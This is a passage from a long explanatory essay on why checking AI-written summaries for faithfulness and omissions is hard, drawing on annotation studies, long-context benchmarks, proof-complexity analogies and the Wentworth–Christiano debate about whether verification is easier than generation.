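Five annotators also answered questions about highlights on summaries written by models. Nearly all thought they needed to read the entire source. One had tried skimming but found it easier to read everything first. Wrong units took the most work, because the annotators had to search the rest of the source before they could confidently mark a unit as unsupported.

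The same project found a shortcut for the less demanding job of ranking summaries. When annotators judged only a random half of each summary's units, their scores put the summaries in nearly the same order as the full scores did. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was between 0.78 and 0.89, which means that about 89% to 95% of pairs kept their order.

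Judging only half of a summary's units is useful for ranking summaries but nearly useless for certifying them, because a single unfaithful unit has an even chance of being in the half that nobody judges. Krishna and colleagues warned that the shortcut might fail for summaries with very few errors. The models they studied made so many errors that this hardly mattered, but it matters more as models improve.

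### Checking one claim at a time

Splitting a summary into small claims makes people more consistent. When annotators scored whole summaries of the science-fiction stories out of 100, their scores had an average standard deviation of 18.5 points. When they judged each claim separately and the researchers averaged the verdicts, it fell to 6.8.

George and Stuhlmüller (2023), in *Factored Verification*, automated the procedure. A model splits the summary into claims, compares each one with the source and gives it a probability $p_i$ of being correct. The probability that a summary of $n$ claims is correct is then

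$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n,$$

on the simplifying assumption that the claims are right or wrong independently of each other. Checking the claims separately helped. In a test on news summaries, half of which contained a planted error, ChatGPT classified 71% correctly when each claim had its own prompt, but only 63% when one prompt covered them all.

The same multiplication applies to a checker's verdicts. For two of their books, Kim and colleagues hired a second reader, who gave the same verdict as the first on 91% of 115 claims. If the two were equally reliable and made their mistakes independently, each was right about 95% of the time. That is impressive for a single claim, but the summaries had about 24 claims each. For 25 verdicts, the chance that all of them are right is

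$$0.95^{25} \approx 0.28.$$

To get all 25 right with 95% probability, a checker would need to be right on 99.8% of claims.

The effect of a mistaken verdict depends on the summary. If all 25 claims are faithful, every mistake is a false alarm, and a checker with this error rate would wrongly reject the summary 72% of the time. A summary with several unfaithful claims is easier to judge because the checker has to catch only one of them. With three unfaithful claims and a 60% chance of catching each, the checker finds at least one 94% of the time. Good summaries, with one unfaithful claim or none, are therefore the difficult ones to judge.

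Errors evidently cluster in some summaries. In the study of 26 books, 72% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's claims were faithful, and its summaries had about 23 claims each. If errors were independent, fewer than one summary in 2,000 would be free of them, but two of the 26 were. If a checker's mistakes also cluster, the chance that all its verdicts are correct is higher than 28%. It can't exceed 95%, because a perfect set of verdicts is never more likely than a single correct one.

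Zhang and colleagues showed that people tend to accept summaries that are mostly right. They found the same leniency within sentences, as people had accepted some that contained an unsupported part. Splitting a summary into smaller claims exposes such parts, but it also means more judgments to get right.

Splitting a summary into claims also removes information. A checker would give the same verdicts if the claims were shuffled, so a summary that tells events in the wrong order can pass. In their general comments, the readers of the 26 books complained about chronology in a third of Claude 3 Opus's summaries and in 62% of Mixtral's, which did worst. They also found that 19% to 46% of summaries, depending on the model, dwelt too much on minor things, a fault that can't be found in any single claim.

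A summary can also imply a false link between accurate claims. "The council cut the repair budget. The bridge closed in April" suggests a cause, even if both sentences are faithful to the source and the closure had nothing to do with money. George and Stuhlmüller found summaries of scientific abstracts that implied a link between two independent findings. They listed this among the errors they would probably have missed if GPT-4 had not flagged them.

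The case of the two engineers is worse, because splitting can hide the error completely. A model that has to replace "the engineer" with a name will produce "Hall approved the repairs" and "Hall wrote the dissent". The report supports both claims, and the mistake exists only in the original sentence.

A checker could add claims about how the existing ones are linked. This takes little extra work for the order of events, since 25 events in sequence have only 24 neighbouring pairs. But a false cause or a merged identity can involve any two claims, and 25 claims form 300 pairs. Most pairs suggest no link and could be ignored, but the checker would have to go back to reading the summary as a whole to find the rest.

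### Errors that readers miss in a one-page story

The estimate that careful readers are right 95% of the time rests on agreement between two people, who could both be wrong. Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) examined this problem in *STORYSUMM*, using 96 model-written summaries of 32 amateur stories from Reddit, most of them less than a page long. Three annotators checked every sentence of every summary. They agreed almost perfectly and judged 35 of the summaries unfaithful.

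The researchers then checked the same summaries in two other ways. First, three of them read each story themselves and discussed their disagreements. At first, all three agreed on only 46% of the summaries. They found 19 unfaithful summaries that the annotators had passed, but missed 11 that the annotators had caught. Separately, GPT-4 suggested possible errors, and three new annotators decided whether each was real. This group found still more, but the suggestions also led them to accept some errors that did not exist. After the researchers removed those and merged the results, 60 of the 96 summaries were unfaithful, including 25 that the original annotators had passed despite their agreement with each other.

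Some of these errors didn't show in any single passage, even though the source fitted on a page. In one story, the narrator asks a woman to be his valentine, she accepts, and he writes that her heart is his. By the end, he has killed her and cut out her heart to eat. The summary describes someone who dreams of finding love. In another story, a man turns a woman down and his husband insults her, but the summary attributes both actions to one man. Only the group with GPT-4's suggestions caught this error. Subbiah and colleagues describe such errors as obvious once someone points them out.

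GPT-4 reached a balanced accuracy of 65% on the merged verdicts when it checked one claim at a time, and 58% when it judged each summary as a whole. Balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful summaries, so guessing would give 50%. Splitting summaries into claims helped again, but it did not make GPT-4 a reliable judge.

### When one passage is enough

Plenty of summaries are easier to check than this. A popular collection of news summaries pairs one-sentence summaries with articles of about 440 words, which take a couple of minutes to read. If a summary copies its sentences almost word for word, the checker can look up each one, and this is where Krishna and colleagues found highlights useful, provided the summary was also mostly correct. (Copying guards against a wrong name or date, but not against a reversal 200 paragraphs later.)

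Even for novels, many claims can be checked against a single passage. Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024), in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, had readers write pairs of nearly identical claims, one true and one false, about 67 books. For 121 pairs, readers also noted how much of the book it took to tell the true claim from the false one. One or two sentences were enough for 12.4% of these pairs and a single longer passage for 39.7%, while the other 47.9% required reasoning over the whole book.

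An example from the project, called NoCha, shows what the last group can involve. Two claims about the novel *The Tainted Cup* differ on whether a character works out what kind of portal a certain key opens. She doesn't, because the object is actually a cure for poisoning, so a passage that calls it a key is little help.

Novelists hold things back on purpose, whereas an inquiry report is usually meant to state its findings clearly and in one place. The figures for novels therefore probably overstate how common non-local errors are in summaries of reports. But a checker who wants to certify a summary has to check the hard claims as well as the easy ones. If one claim in ten required distant passages to check, and these claims were spread at random, 93% of summaries with 25 claims would contain at least one such claim.

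### Newer models

In tests by Karpinska and colleagues in 2024, models judged claims about a book less accurately when checking them required more of the text. The claims came in pairs, and a model got credit only if it judged both correctly, which guessing would achieve 25% of the time. The six commercial models averaged 59.8% on pairs that required a sentence or two, 47.6% on those that required a longer passage and 41.6% on those that required the whole book. Human readers judged 97% of individual claims correctly.

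Retrieving excerpts helped mainly with local claims. When GPT-4o received the 50 excerpts that best matched a claim instead of the whole book, it got 73% of the sentence-level pairs right, but only 41% of the pairs that needed the whole book. Extra text could also lower accuracy. On claims about one story in a collection, Claude 3 Opus scored up to 44.5 points lower when it received the entire collection than when it received only that story.

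Scores rose quickly after that. GPT-4o had the best overall score in June 2024, at 55.8% of pairs. Pham, Chang and Iyyer (2025) report in *CLIPPER* that OpenAI's o1-preview led with 67.4% by February 2025. They also trained a small open model to verify claims that another model had written from chapter outlines. Its score on new claims of this kind rose from 28% to 76%, but its score on claims written by human readers rose only from 17% to 32%. They attribute the difference to details that the outlines leave out, so a judge trained on outlines may not learn to catch errors in those details.

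*ClueWeaver* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer but small models on claims from the same project. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 64.9% and GPT-5 nano 60.4%. These scores appear to count each claim separately, so guessing would give 50%. They are therefore much weaker than o1-preview's 67.4%, which counts pairs of claims. The best local model, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, scored 59.5%, but it received only as much of each book as fitted in its input.

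Results from small models are weak evidence about the best ones. But larger models from late 2025, including GPT-5.2, still struggled to spot errors in summaries of long fiction in the *LongNovel* test. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) found that fact-checking accuracy fell as inputs got longer and depended on where in the input the evidence was. None of these tests included the leading models of late 2026, which have very likely improved on these scores. But even a judge that was right on 95% of claims, far above most of these scores, would get all 25 verdicts right only about a quarter of the time.

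Harder cases also seem to take more reasoning. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a cited source fits the point it is cited for. Every model had recall of at least 93% on easy cases, but recall on hard cases ranged from 52% to 83%. When GPT-5.4 reasoned at length before answering, its recall on hard cases rose from 64% to 82%, with no increase in false positives.

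## Why a flaw can be shown briefly and soundness cannot

The third premise is that soundness has no short certificate. If it had one, the writer could supply it with the summary, and a checker could skip most of the reading and most of the comparisons between distant passages. A single flaw often has a short certificate, since one paragraph number can be enough to reject the bridge summary. The difference comes from the form of the statements a checker has to prove.

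### One paragraph or all of them

A checker can rely on what a writer provides only to the extent that the source supports it, so the natural measure of a certificate is how much of the source the checker has to read. Suppose the source has paragraphs $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n$. A set $C$ of these paragraphs is a certificate for a statement if the statement holds for every possible source that has the paragraphs of $C$ in the same places, whatever the other paragraphs contain. Its size is the number of paragraphs in $C$.

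Paragraph 31 alone proves the statement "some paragraph dates the discovery of the cracks to March", whatever the other 399 paragraphs contain.

"The council was never warned" depends on a different kind of statement, that no paragraph records a warning. Suppose the writer leaves out paragraph 212 and offers the other 399 as a certificate. Another report could match this one in all 399 and record a warning in paragraph 212, so the 399 paragraphs can't prove the statement. The same is true whichever paragraph is left out, so the only certificate is the whole report. A single paragraph that records a warning would disprove the statement.

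"Cost was the main reason for the delay" can take a lot of reading to prove or disprove. As a crude model, suppose each paragraph cites cost, cites another cause or cites none, and cost is the main reason if more paragraphs cite it than cite all other causes combined. Say that of 400 paragraphs, 40 cite cost, 25 cite another cause and 335 cite none. Showing the checker only the 40 doesn't prove the claim, because the other 360 could all cite the contractor. The 40 are enough only when fewer than 40 paragraphs remain unread, so the smallest certificate has 361 paragraphs. If 40 paragraphs cited another cause and only 25 cited cost, disproving the claim would take 360.

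| Statement | Paragraphs needed to prove it if true | Paragraphs needed to disprove it if false |
|---|---|---|
| Some paragraph dates the cracks to March | 1 | 400 |
| No paragraph records a warning to the council | 400 | 1 |
| More paragraphs blame cost than blame anything else | 361 | 360 |
| The summary leaves out no important paragraph | 400 | 1 |

Summaries of real reports are usually easier to check than in the crude model. An inquiry tends to state what it thinks the main reason was, and a paragraph that gives cost as that reason is a short certificate for the claim "the inquiry concluded that cost was the main reason".

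However, the claim about March is somewhat harder to check than the table suggests. It is faithful only if no later paragraph corrects the date, and that condition has the same form as "no paragraph records a warning". Checkers normally skip this step because inquiries rarely correct their own dates.

Some flaws can't be shown briefly either. If the summary claimed that the mayor visited the bridge in April, and the report never mentioned a visit, no quotation would prove the claim wrong. The checker would have to establish that none of the 400 paragraphs mentions it. Kim and colleagues' readers found such claims fairly often in book summaries. A strict checker can avoid this search by requiring the writer to provide evidence. If the visit is in the report, the writer can easily cite the paragraph, and if the writer cites nothing, the checker can strike the claim.

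### What NP and coNP have to do with it

Computer scientists study a similar asymmetry. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Does this giant Sudoku have a solution?" is in NP, because a correctly filled grid proves that it does. coNP is the class for which every "no" has such a certificate. "Is this giant Sudoku impossible?" is in coNP, because a correctly filled grid proves the answer is no. But if the puzzle is impossible, nobody knows of a kind of short certificate that would always prove it.

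"Does some paragraph contradict the summary?" has the same form as the NP question, and "Is the summary free of contradictions?" has the same form as the coNP one. The similarity is only in form. For a giant Sudoku, working without a certificate may mean trying an astronomical number of grids, which would take far longer than reading 400 paragraphs. For a summary, a certificate is useful only if it saves most of the reading. The difference between NP and coNP is also harder to prove. The result for "no paragraph records a warning" can be proved in a few sentences, but nobody has proved that NP and coNP differ, and a proof would also settle the P versus NP question.

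### How far partial reading gets

Suppose exactly one paragraph records a warning to the council, and it is equally likely to be any of the 400. A checker who reads $k$ paragraphs finds it with probability

$$\frac{k}{400}.$$

If only one of 400 paragraphs reveals the flaw, reading 100 of them gives a 25% chance of finding it. A 95% chance requires reading 380, and certainty requires reading all 400. The reading order makes no difference, since each paragraph is equally likely to be the one that reveals the flaw.

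An error that leaves several traces is much easier to catch than one revealed only by a single remark in an otherwise unhelpful chapter. If five paragraphs record warnings, a checker who reads 100 at random has a 76% chance of finding at least one. With ten such paragraphs, the chance rises to about 95%.

A real report also offers hints about where to look, such as headings and an index. Suppose the checker thinks at first that there is a 20% chance that the report records a warning. If she reads 100 random paragraphs and finds nothing, and there would be at most one such paragraph to find, the chance falls to

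$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.75}{0.2 \times 0.75 + 0.8} \approx 0.16.$$

If she instead uses a search tool that would find a warning 90% of the time, an empty result lowers the chance that there is one to about 2.4%. A few minutes of searching therefore lowers the chance far more than an hour of random reading would. Removing the remaining 2.4% takes much longer, because she has to read all the paragraphs that the search passed over.

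Certifying a summary is still tractable. Reading the whole report takes five hours, or 45 seconds per paragraph, and a report twice as long takes twice as long to read. By contrast, someone looking for the right setting of 400 switches by trial and error faces about $10^{120}$ combinations, and each extra switch doubles that number. For a language model that can process the report for a few cents, the cost of certifying is negligible.

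The bound counts only the paragraphs read, though, not the thinking that goes with them. A checker who reads all 400 but doesn't notice that two engineers are called Hall will still miss the error of treating them as one person.

### Sampling gives a rate

Someone who only wants an error rate can check a much smaller sample. Suppose an organisation has 10,000 summaries of different reports, each about as long as the bridge report. It picks 300 at random, certifies each one and finds no errors. By the formula Lijo gives, it can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of all the summaries are unsound. At 310 minutes per check, the sample takes 1,550 hours, while checking everything would take nearly 52,000.

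This is a useful result for the effort, but 1% of 10,000 still allows about 100 unsound summaries, and the sample does not show which ones they are. The sample size needed to support a given rate barely depends on the total number of summaries. With a million summaries, a clean sample of 300 would support the same 1% limit, which would allow about 10,000 unsound ones. To have a 95% chance of catching a single unsound summary among 10,000, the organisation would have to certify 9,500 of them, for the same reason that finding one paragraph among 400 takes 380 checks.

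Sampling within one source works the same way. A checker who reads 100 random paragraphs of the bridge report and finds no warning can be 95% confident that no more than ten of the 400 paragraphs record one. But the summary's claim that "the council was never warned" is wrong if even one does. The sample supports only a weaker statement, such as "the report rarely mentions warnings to the council".

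### Proofs that a checker can read in part

Theorists have tried to improve on sampling by letting the checker question a helper who has read everything. In an interactive proof of proximity, the checker doesn't trust the helper and looks up only a small part of the input herself. For a wide class of computations, it is enough to look up roughly the square root of the input's length, or about 1,000 places in an input of a million.

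"Proximity" here means that the checker will probably reject an input that is far from every valid one, but may well accept an invalid input that is closer. An input is far if it differs from every valid one in at least some fraction $\varepsilon$ of its places. For "no paragraph records a warning", an $\varepsilon$ of 10% means that at least 40 of the 400 paragraphs are offending, and reading 29 at random is enough to find one with about 95% probability, even without a helper. A single offending paragraph corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of 1/400, and the saving then disappears.

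No conversation with a helper, however clever, can improve the checker's chances here. Suppose one version of the bridge report has no warning, and another is identical except for a warning in one random paragraph. If the checker has the version with the warning, a dishonest helper can send her exactly the messages an honest helper would send about the clean one. She will see a difference only if she looks up the changed paragraph. If she looks up 100 paragraphs, she has a 25% chance of finding it, the same as without a helper.

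A trusted person could read the source once and encode it so that a change to one paragraph shows up almost everywhere. Later checks would then not need to read the whole source. But someone still has to do the first reading, and these methods apply to precisely defined computations. They could prove that a particular model processed all 400 paragraphs and returned "no warning found". This would rule out lying about what the model computed, but it wouldn't show that the model was right.

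The argument about the dishonest helper assumes the checker has only one helper. A second helper who wanted to expose the writer could name the paragraph.

### What a citation proves

Many AI tools now attach citations or links to the claims in a summary. If the bridge summary had 25 claims, each with a link to one paragraph, a checker could read all the linked paragraphs in about 19 minutes instead of spending five hours on the report. She would catch made-up quotations and wrong dates, and she could reject any claim whose link didn't lead to supporting text.

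A citation can fully prove that a passage is in the source, but it only partly proves the claim it accompanies. Suppose paragraph 88 of a report says "the council was never warned", but the speaker is the council's lawyer, and the inquiry rejects his account in paragraph 212. A summary that cited paragraph 88 for that claim would link to an accurate quotation and still be wrong. A checker who also read paragraphs 87 and 89 might learn who is speaking, but would have to read paragraph 212 to learn that the inquiry didn't believe him.

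For some claims, it isn't clear what the writer should cite. A list of every paragraph would be accurate but unhelpful. One of Kim and colleagues' readers similarly suggested that the right citation would be the whole book.

*Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for checking a summary against many documents at once. The tool splits each summary sentence into claims and searches the documents for sentences that resemble each claim in meaning or wording. A language model then labels each claim as supported, contradicted or lacking sufficient evidence. The user sees the label, the model's explanation and the highlighted evidence.

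In one of their examples, a summary of eight documents about Hurricane Harvey says that the storm grew quickly over unusually warm water and reached Texas as a Category 5 storm. The tool finds support for the quick growth in one document, but in another it highlights two sentences that put the storm at Category 4 at landfall. A user can reject the claim from those two sentences alone.

In a test, 18 people each used three versions of the tool on collections of 60 documents. All three had the same labels and highlights, but one showed the documents in a plain list, another arranged them by the part of the summary they matched, and the third grouped them by topic. People completed ten tasks with each version. They averaged 6.33 correct answers with the list and 8.61 with each of the other two. They took 12.25 minutes on average with the list and 8.24 with the version that followed the summary.

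The improvement came mainly from tasks about relevance, such as identifying the topics in the collection, where the new arrangements raised accuracy by more than 70 percentage points. The arrangements helped little with the three tasks that involved checking whether the documents supported the summary. When people had to find the claim that no document supported or contradicted, there was no significant change in accuracy, time or confidence. When they had to select the documents that a sentence's label was based on, the arrangement that followed the summary made them more confident but not detectably more accurate.

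With so few participants, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also couldn't show whether citations help, because everyone had them. But 8.24 minutes for 60 documents is about eight seconds per document, so people can't have read the collections and must have relied heavily on the tool's labels and highlights.

This matters most for the label "insufficient evidence", which the model assigns based only on the sentences that the search retrieved. If the search missed a relevant sentence, the label doesn't account for it, and the user is unlikely to find it either, because the tool shrinks passages where it found no evidence to small placeholders. The user can check a "contradicted" label by reading the evidence shown, but checking "insufficient evidence" would require reading the passages that the tool hides.

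Grouping documents by topic may help reveal large gaps in coverage. In another of Xu and colleagues' examples, the display showed that the summary largely ignored a group of 26 of the 60 documents. Sampling would also catch a gap that large. Grouping would not reveal that a summary had left out a single dissenting engineer, because one dissent would not form a group.

### The dispute between Wentworth and Christiano

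John Wentworth and Paul Christiano, who both work on AI alignment, have argued about whether checking is easier than producing in general. Much of their disagreement stems from the difference between showing that something has a flaw and showing that it has none.

Wentworth thinks the belief that checking is easier rests too much on examples like Sudoku. These come from NP, which is defined as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. Writing one is easy, but no method can decide for every program whether it halts.

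Christiano answers that a checker doesn't have to accept every program. If he asks for a program that halts and receives one he can't make sense of, he can send it back and ask for another. He compares this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Confirming that a pile of 6.0000001 inches is tall enough would take very precise instruments, but he can ask for a taller pile instead.

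When a task has only one right answer, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, a checker can do it again and compare the results, which takes little more work than the task itself. This method works badly for summaries, because two sound summaries of the bridge report might have few sentences in common. A checker who had written her own would still have to decide whether each difference was an error.

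Christiano's everyday examples are that reviewing a paper takes less work than writing it and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into committing it. Wei's similar example is that a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but anyone can quickly see whether it is working.

Wentworth objects that these jobs are easy only because nobody expects the checker to catch everything. If missing a problem in a paper carried the death penalty, he says, almost nobody would feel competent to review one. Christiano replies that if making an error carried the death penalty, nobody would feel competent to write one either. He thinks a meaningful chance of catching cheating is enough for delegating work to AI.

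They agree that showing software to be secure is hard, because an attacker can concentrate on one weak spot while a defender has to protect every spot. Christiano proposes dividing the checker's job as well. AI systems can do the difficult work of finding security holes, and confirming a correctly reported hole is usually easy. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike makes the same argument about subtle bugs in a large codebase. He and his colleagues have also had models write critiques of summaries for human judges.

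Christiano challenged Wentworth to produce a security hole that is hard to confirm even after someone has pointed it out. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to recognize such holes, so not having seen any proves little. He suggested jury trials as indirect evidence, since juries are unreliable even though lawyers on each side point out the other's mistakes. Christiano thought one could still look for holes that take an hour or a hundred hours to confirm. In software, someone who claims to have found a hole can settle the dispute by successfully attacking the system. Christiano had looked at entries to a contest for innocent-looking programs with hidden flaws, and found that laypeople could understand the flaws fairly quickly once someone explained them.

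Another participant questioned what confirming reported problems achieves. An AI reports a problem, people fix it, and the AI reports another, but they never learn that the program does what they want. Fixing one problem can also create a different one.

Schneier's *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016) quotes Cormac Herley's argument that observation can show a computer system to be insecure but can never show an arbitrary system to be secure. A new attack is a reason to add a protection, but no observation can prove an existing protection unnecessary, so protections pile up. Edsger Dijkstra similarly wrote, as quoted in the University of Waterloo's *W13 Review*, that software testing can reveal bugs but is "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence".

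*Guarantees in Security* (2024) accepts this and still recommends repeatedly looking for evidence against the system's security, then changing both the system and the method that was supposed to protect it. If the method stays the same, the same kind of flaw will keep getting through. Repeating these steps can steadily improve the system without ever settling whether it is secure.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth later guessed that Christiano believes something stronger than his slogan, namely that checking is easy in some general sense. If checking were easy in that sense, delegation would work almost everywhere. But checking can be easier than doing the work without being easy. For example, checking a book summary takes only slightly less time than writing one, because both start with reading the book.

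### Both sides applied to summaries

Christiano's point holds for many flaws in summaries. A critic, human or AI, who reports that paragraph 212 records a warning saves the checker up to five hours. A mistaken or dishonest critic does little harm, because the checker can read the paragraph.

Two kinds of flaw from the bridge example seem to meet Christiano's challenge, since they are hard to confirm even after someone reports them. A critic might say that no paragraph mentions the mayor's visit, or that cost was not the main reason, but the critic can't cite a paragraph that settles either point. A checker can still handle both if the writer and the critic have to answer each other. For the mayor's visit, the writer must name a paragraph that mentions it or withdraw the claim.

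The main reason a flaw can be shown briefly is that a disagreement about a total can be narrowed to a single paragraph. In the crude model, each paragraph blames cost, something else or nothing, and the writer and the critic each say how many paragraphs blame cost and how many blame something else. If they disagree about a total, each gives separate counts for the two halves of the report, and they must disagree about at least one half. They split that half in the same way, and after at most nine rounds they are down to one paragraph. The checker reads only that paragraph to see who was wrong, whereas a certificate for the claim would have taken 361 paragraphs.

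Real disputes about causes can't be settled by counting, because one paragraph may matter more than ten others, and the two sides may disagree about its weight even after reading it. The method also does nothing without a disagreement. If the writer and the critic both overlooked the warning in paragraph 212, neither will point the checker to it.

How much a critic's silence is worth depends on how often the critic would have spoken up. Suppose 30% of summaries contain one flaw and the rest none, and that the critic finds a flaw 80% of the time and raises no false alarms. When the critic reports nothing, the chance that the summary still has a flaw is

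$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.2}{0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7} \approx 0.08.$$

If a second critic is equally good, makes its mistakes independently, and also finds no flaw, the figure falls below 2%. But it stays at 8% if every added critic always misses the same flaws as the first. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this kind of systematic error in research by AI agents.

Someone also has to measure the critic's 80% success rate. They can plant errors in good summaries and count how many the critic catches, but planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. The alternative is to have people check a sample of summaries by reading the sources, so the slow method is still necessary, though only for the sample.

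Fixing flaws one at a time can introduce new ones. After the critic points to paragraph 212, the writer might change "the council was never warned" to "the council was warned once". The new claim is false if paragraph 305 records another warning, and ruling that out requires rereading the whole report. The writer could safely have written "the council was warned at least once", because paragraph 212 is enough to show it, assuming no later paragraph contradicts it.

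A checker can follow Christiano's advice and send back claims that are hard to check. The writer could then replace claims that use "never", "only" or "main" with statements that one or two passages can support, or attribute them to the inquiry if the inquiry made them. The summary would be much easier to check but sometimes less useful, since a councillor may want to know whether the council was *ever* warned. Rewording can't help with the engineer's dissent, because the claim that nothing important is missing covers all 400 paragraphs and the writer never wrote it down, so the checker can't send it back.

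## Why missing content is hard to notice

A summary doesn't show what it leaves out. A checker can catch a false claim by looking it up in the source, but to notice that, say, an engineer's dissent is missing, she has to work out what the summary should contain. That is half the work of writing it, and the only part she skips is putting it into words.

### To find an omission, name it

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) make this argument precise for answer keys, the lists of correct answers that language models now often write for tests. The argument also applies to summaries. Suppose a checker has an infallible adviser who will answer any question of the form "does this belong in the summary?" She can ask about each of the three statements, and one question is enough to identify a statement that doesn't belong. But she can discover that the dissent is missing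 only if she already thought to ask about it. If she never asks, the adviser's answers will be the same whether or not the dissent belongs. With the source in hand she could ask about every paragraph, but then she would have to go through the same 400 decisions as the writer.

A checker can occasionally detect an omission by counting. If the inquiry's contents page lists six findings and the summary covers five, she knows that one is missing, but not yet which one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that she must still find the missing item to fix the summary.

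People who measure coverage for a living have long accepted that somebody must do the selecting first. Nenkova and Passonneau (2004), in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, introduced the Pyramid method, which starts by collecting several human-written summaries of the same material. Annotators identify the pieces of content in them, whatever the wording, and give each piece a weight equal to the number of summaries that express it. A new summary then gets the score

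$$\frac{\text{total weight of the pieces it contains}}{\text{highest total possible with that many pieces}}.$$

Suppose five people summarize the bridge report. All five mention the cracks, four mention cost, three mention the dissent and one mentions the detour for buses. A new summary that has only the cracks and the detour earns 5 + 1 = 6. The best two pieces would have earned 5 + 4 = 9, so it scores 0.67. (A summary with nothing but the cracks would score a perfect 1, because this formula rates the choice of content and not the amount.)

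Judging one summary this way requires five others. That is reasonable for a researcher comparing thirty systems on the same source, since the same five summaries serve for all thirty, but it is impractical for a councillor with a single summary to check. The weights also show that omission is a matter of degree. Two of the five people left out the dissent, and presumably they didn't think this was a mistake.

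### Planted errors and planted gaps

Chen and colleagues tested the argument by damaging answer keys. Each of 240 keys listed the words that a dictionary database gives for a particular meaning. A model reviewed each key in three versions: intact, with two wrong words added, and with two correct words removed. It could propose words to delete and to add.

| Reviewer | Planted wrong words caught | Removed words restored | Unsupported words added to an intact key |
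|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The largest model seems to be much better at restoring words, but it added words everywhere, including an average of more than five to keys that needed none. Some of those additions may be real synonyms missing from the database, which makes this version of the test a little unfair.

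A second version removed that problem. The reviewer, now GPT-5.1, was given a list of 15 words, a mechanical rule such as "contains a double letter", and a key meant to list every word that fits the rule. It caught 94% of the wrong entries and restored 64% of the missing ones, but it also proposed deleting something from 64% of the intact keys and adding something to 54% of them. Subtracting these false alarms leaves 30 percentage points for wrong entries and 9 for missing ones, and the 9 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

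This result is awkward for the argument about naming, because the reviewer had all 15 candidates in front of it and only had to go down the list. Something besides not knowing what to look for must have been going wrong. Part of it may be haste. When GPT-5.1 wrote such keys itself, its F1 was 0.67 if it had to answer at once and 0.98 if it could reason first, so a reviewer with time to reason might also do better. (The same study found that models write faulty test suites for code.)

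If reviewers mostly delete, repeated review makes a text more faithful but no more complete. The first of five rounds could remove the bridge summary's false claim about the council, and the summary could still omit the engineer after the fifth.

### When the original is there to compare

In an even simpler test, the model gets the original text and a copy with lines missing, and must identify the missing lines. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) used this test on poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to software, with about a tenth of the lines removed. The inputs averaged only 5,000 tokens. The task requires no judgement about importance, and an ordinary file-comparison program would find the missing lines instantly.

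The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average F1 of 0.71, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning had 0.70. These models date from the first half of 2025 and are several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The comparison between omissions and insertions is more useful. Fu and colleagues inserted sentences from *Harry Potter* into poems and software changes instead of removing lines, keeping the rate the same. Three models found nearly all the insertions in poems, with an F1 of about 0.995, and scored at least 0.86 on software. Their scores for omissions were about 57% lower on average.

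The comparison between spotting added text and spotting missing text is not quite fair, because a sentence about Hogwarts in the middle of a nineteenth-century poem is conspicuous even to someone who hasn't seen the original. A plausible extra verse would have been harder to spot. Still, it is hard to explain the size of the difference by that alone, because the models had the original and only needed to compare.

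Reasoning before answering raised scores by only about 8%, even though the models' reasoning averaged nearly three times the length of the document. Fu and colleagues suspect that the models were reconstructing the original as they looked for gaps.

### Attention and gaps

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in how these models read. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text with a mechanism called attention. At each step the model forms a query, a vector that represents what it is looking for, and compares it with a key, another vector, for every position in the text so far. Position $i$ gets the weight

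$$a_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}},$$

where $q$ is the query, $k_i$ is the key at position $i$ and $d$ is the length of the vectors. A false line has keys, so a query can find it. A deleted line has no position in the copy and therefore no key. The weights also always add up to 1, so a query that matches nothing well doesn't come back empty. It comes back with whatever matched least badly.

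To test the idea, the researchers replaced each removed line with a marker indicating that a line was missing. Scores rose by about 36% on average, as one would expect if the models had needed something to attend to.

However, a marker also shows the reader where each gap is and how many there are, which would help a person too. The deleted line also has keys in the original, which the model can see. The model could go through the original line by line and look for each line's match in the copy, so the architecture doesn't rule out the task. The same Claude model scored 0.96 on number sequences and 0.40 on software changes, with the same attention mechanism. The attention explanation is a plausible reason why gaps are harder to notice than insertions, but it can't fully explain the difficulty, and nobody has yet shown that it applies inside a model that is judging a summary. Markers can't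 fix the problem either, because anyone who could place one in the bridge summary would already know about the dissent.

### Judges that miss what a note leaves out

Clinical notes are closer to summaries. Many doctors now use AI tools that listen to a consultation and draft the note. In three audits of such notes, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. Kim and colleagues' readers also complained about omissions in book summaries. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) asked whether an LLM judge that reads both the transcript and the clinical note would catch omissions. They work for a company that sells evaluation tools, and they designed one of the remedies they recommend.

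Researchers built 500 pairs of consultation notes. One note in each pair was intact, and the other had a single flaw. In 298 pairs, the flawed note lacked a fact from the consultation, and in the other 202 it had a fact added or altered. Removing a fact was surprisingly difficult. Nearly a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in the note, and 44% of attempts to delete every trace of a fact failed, mostly because the fact remained somewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

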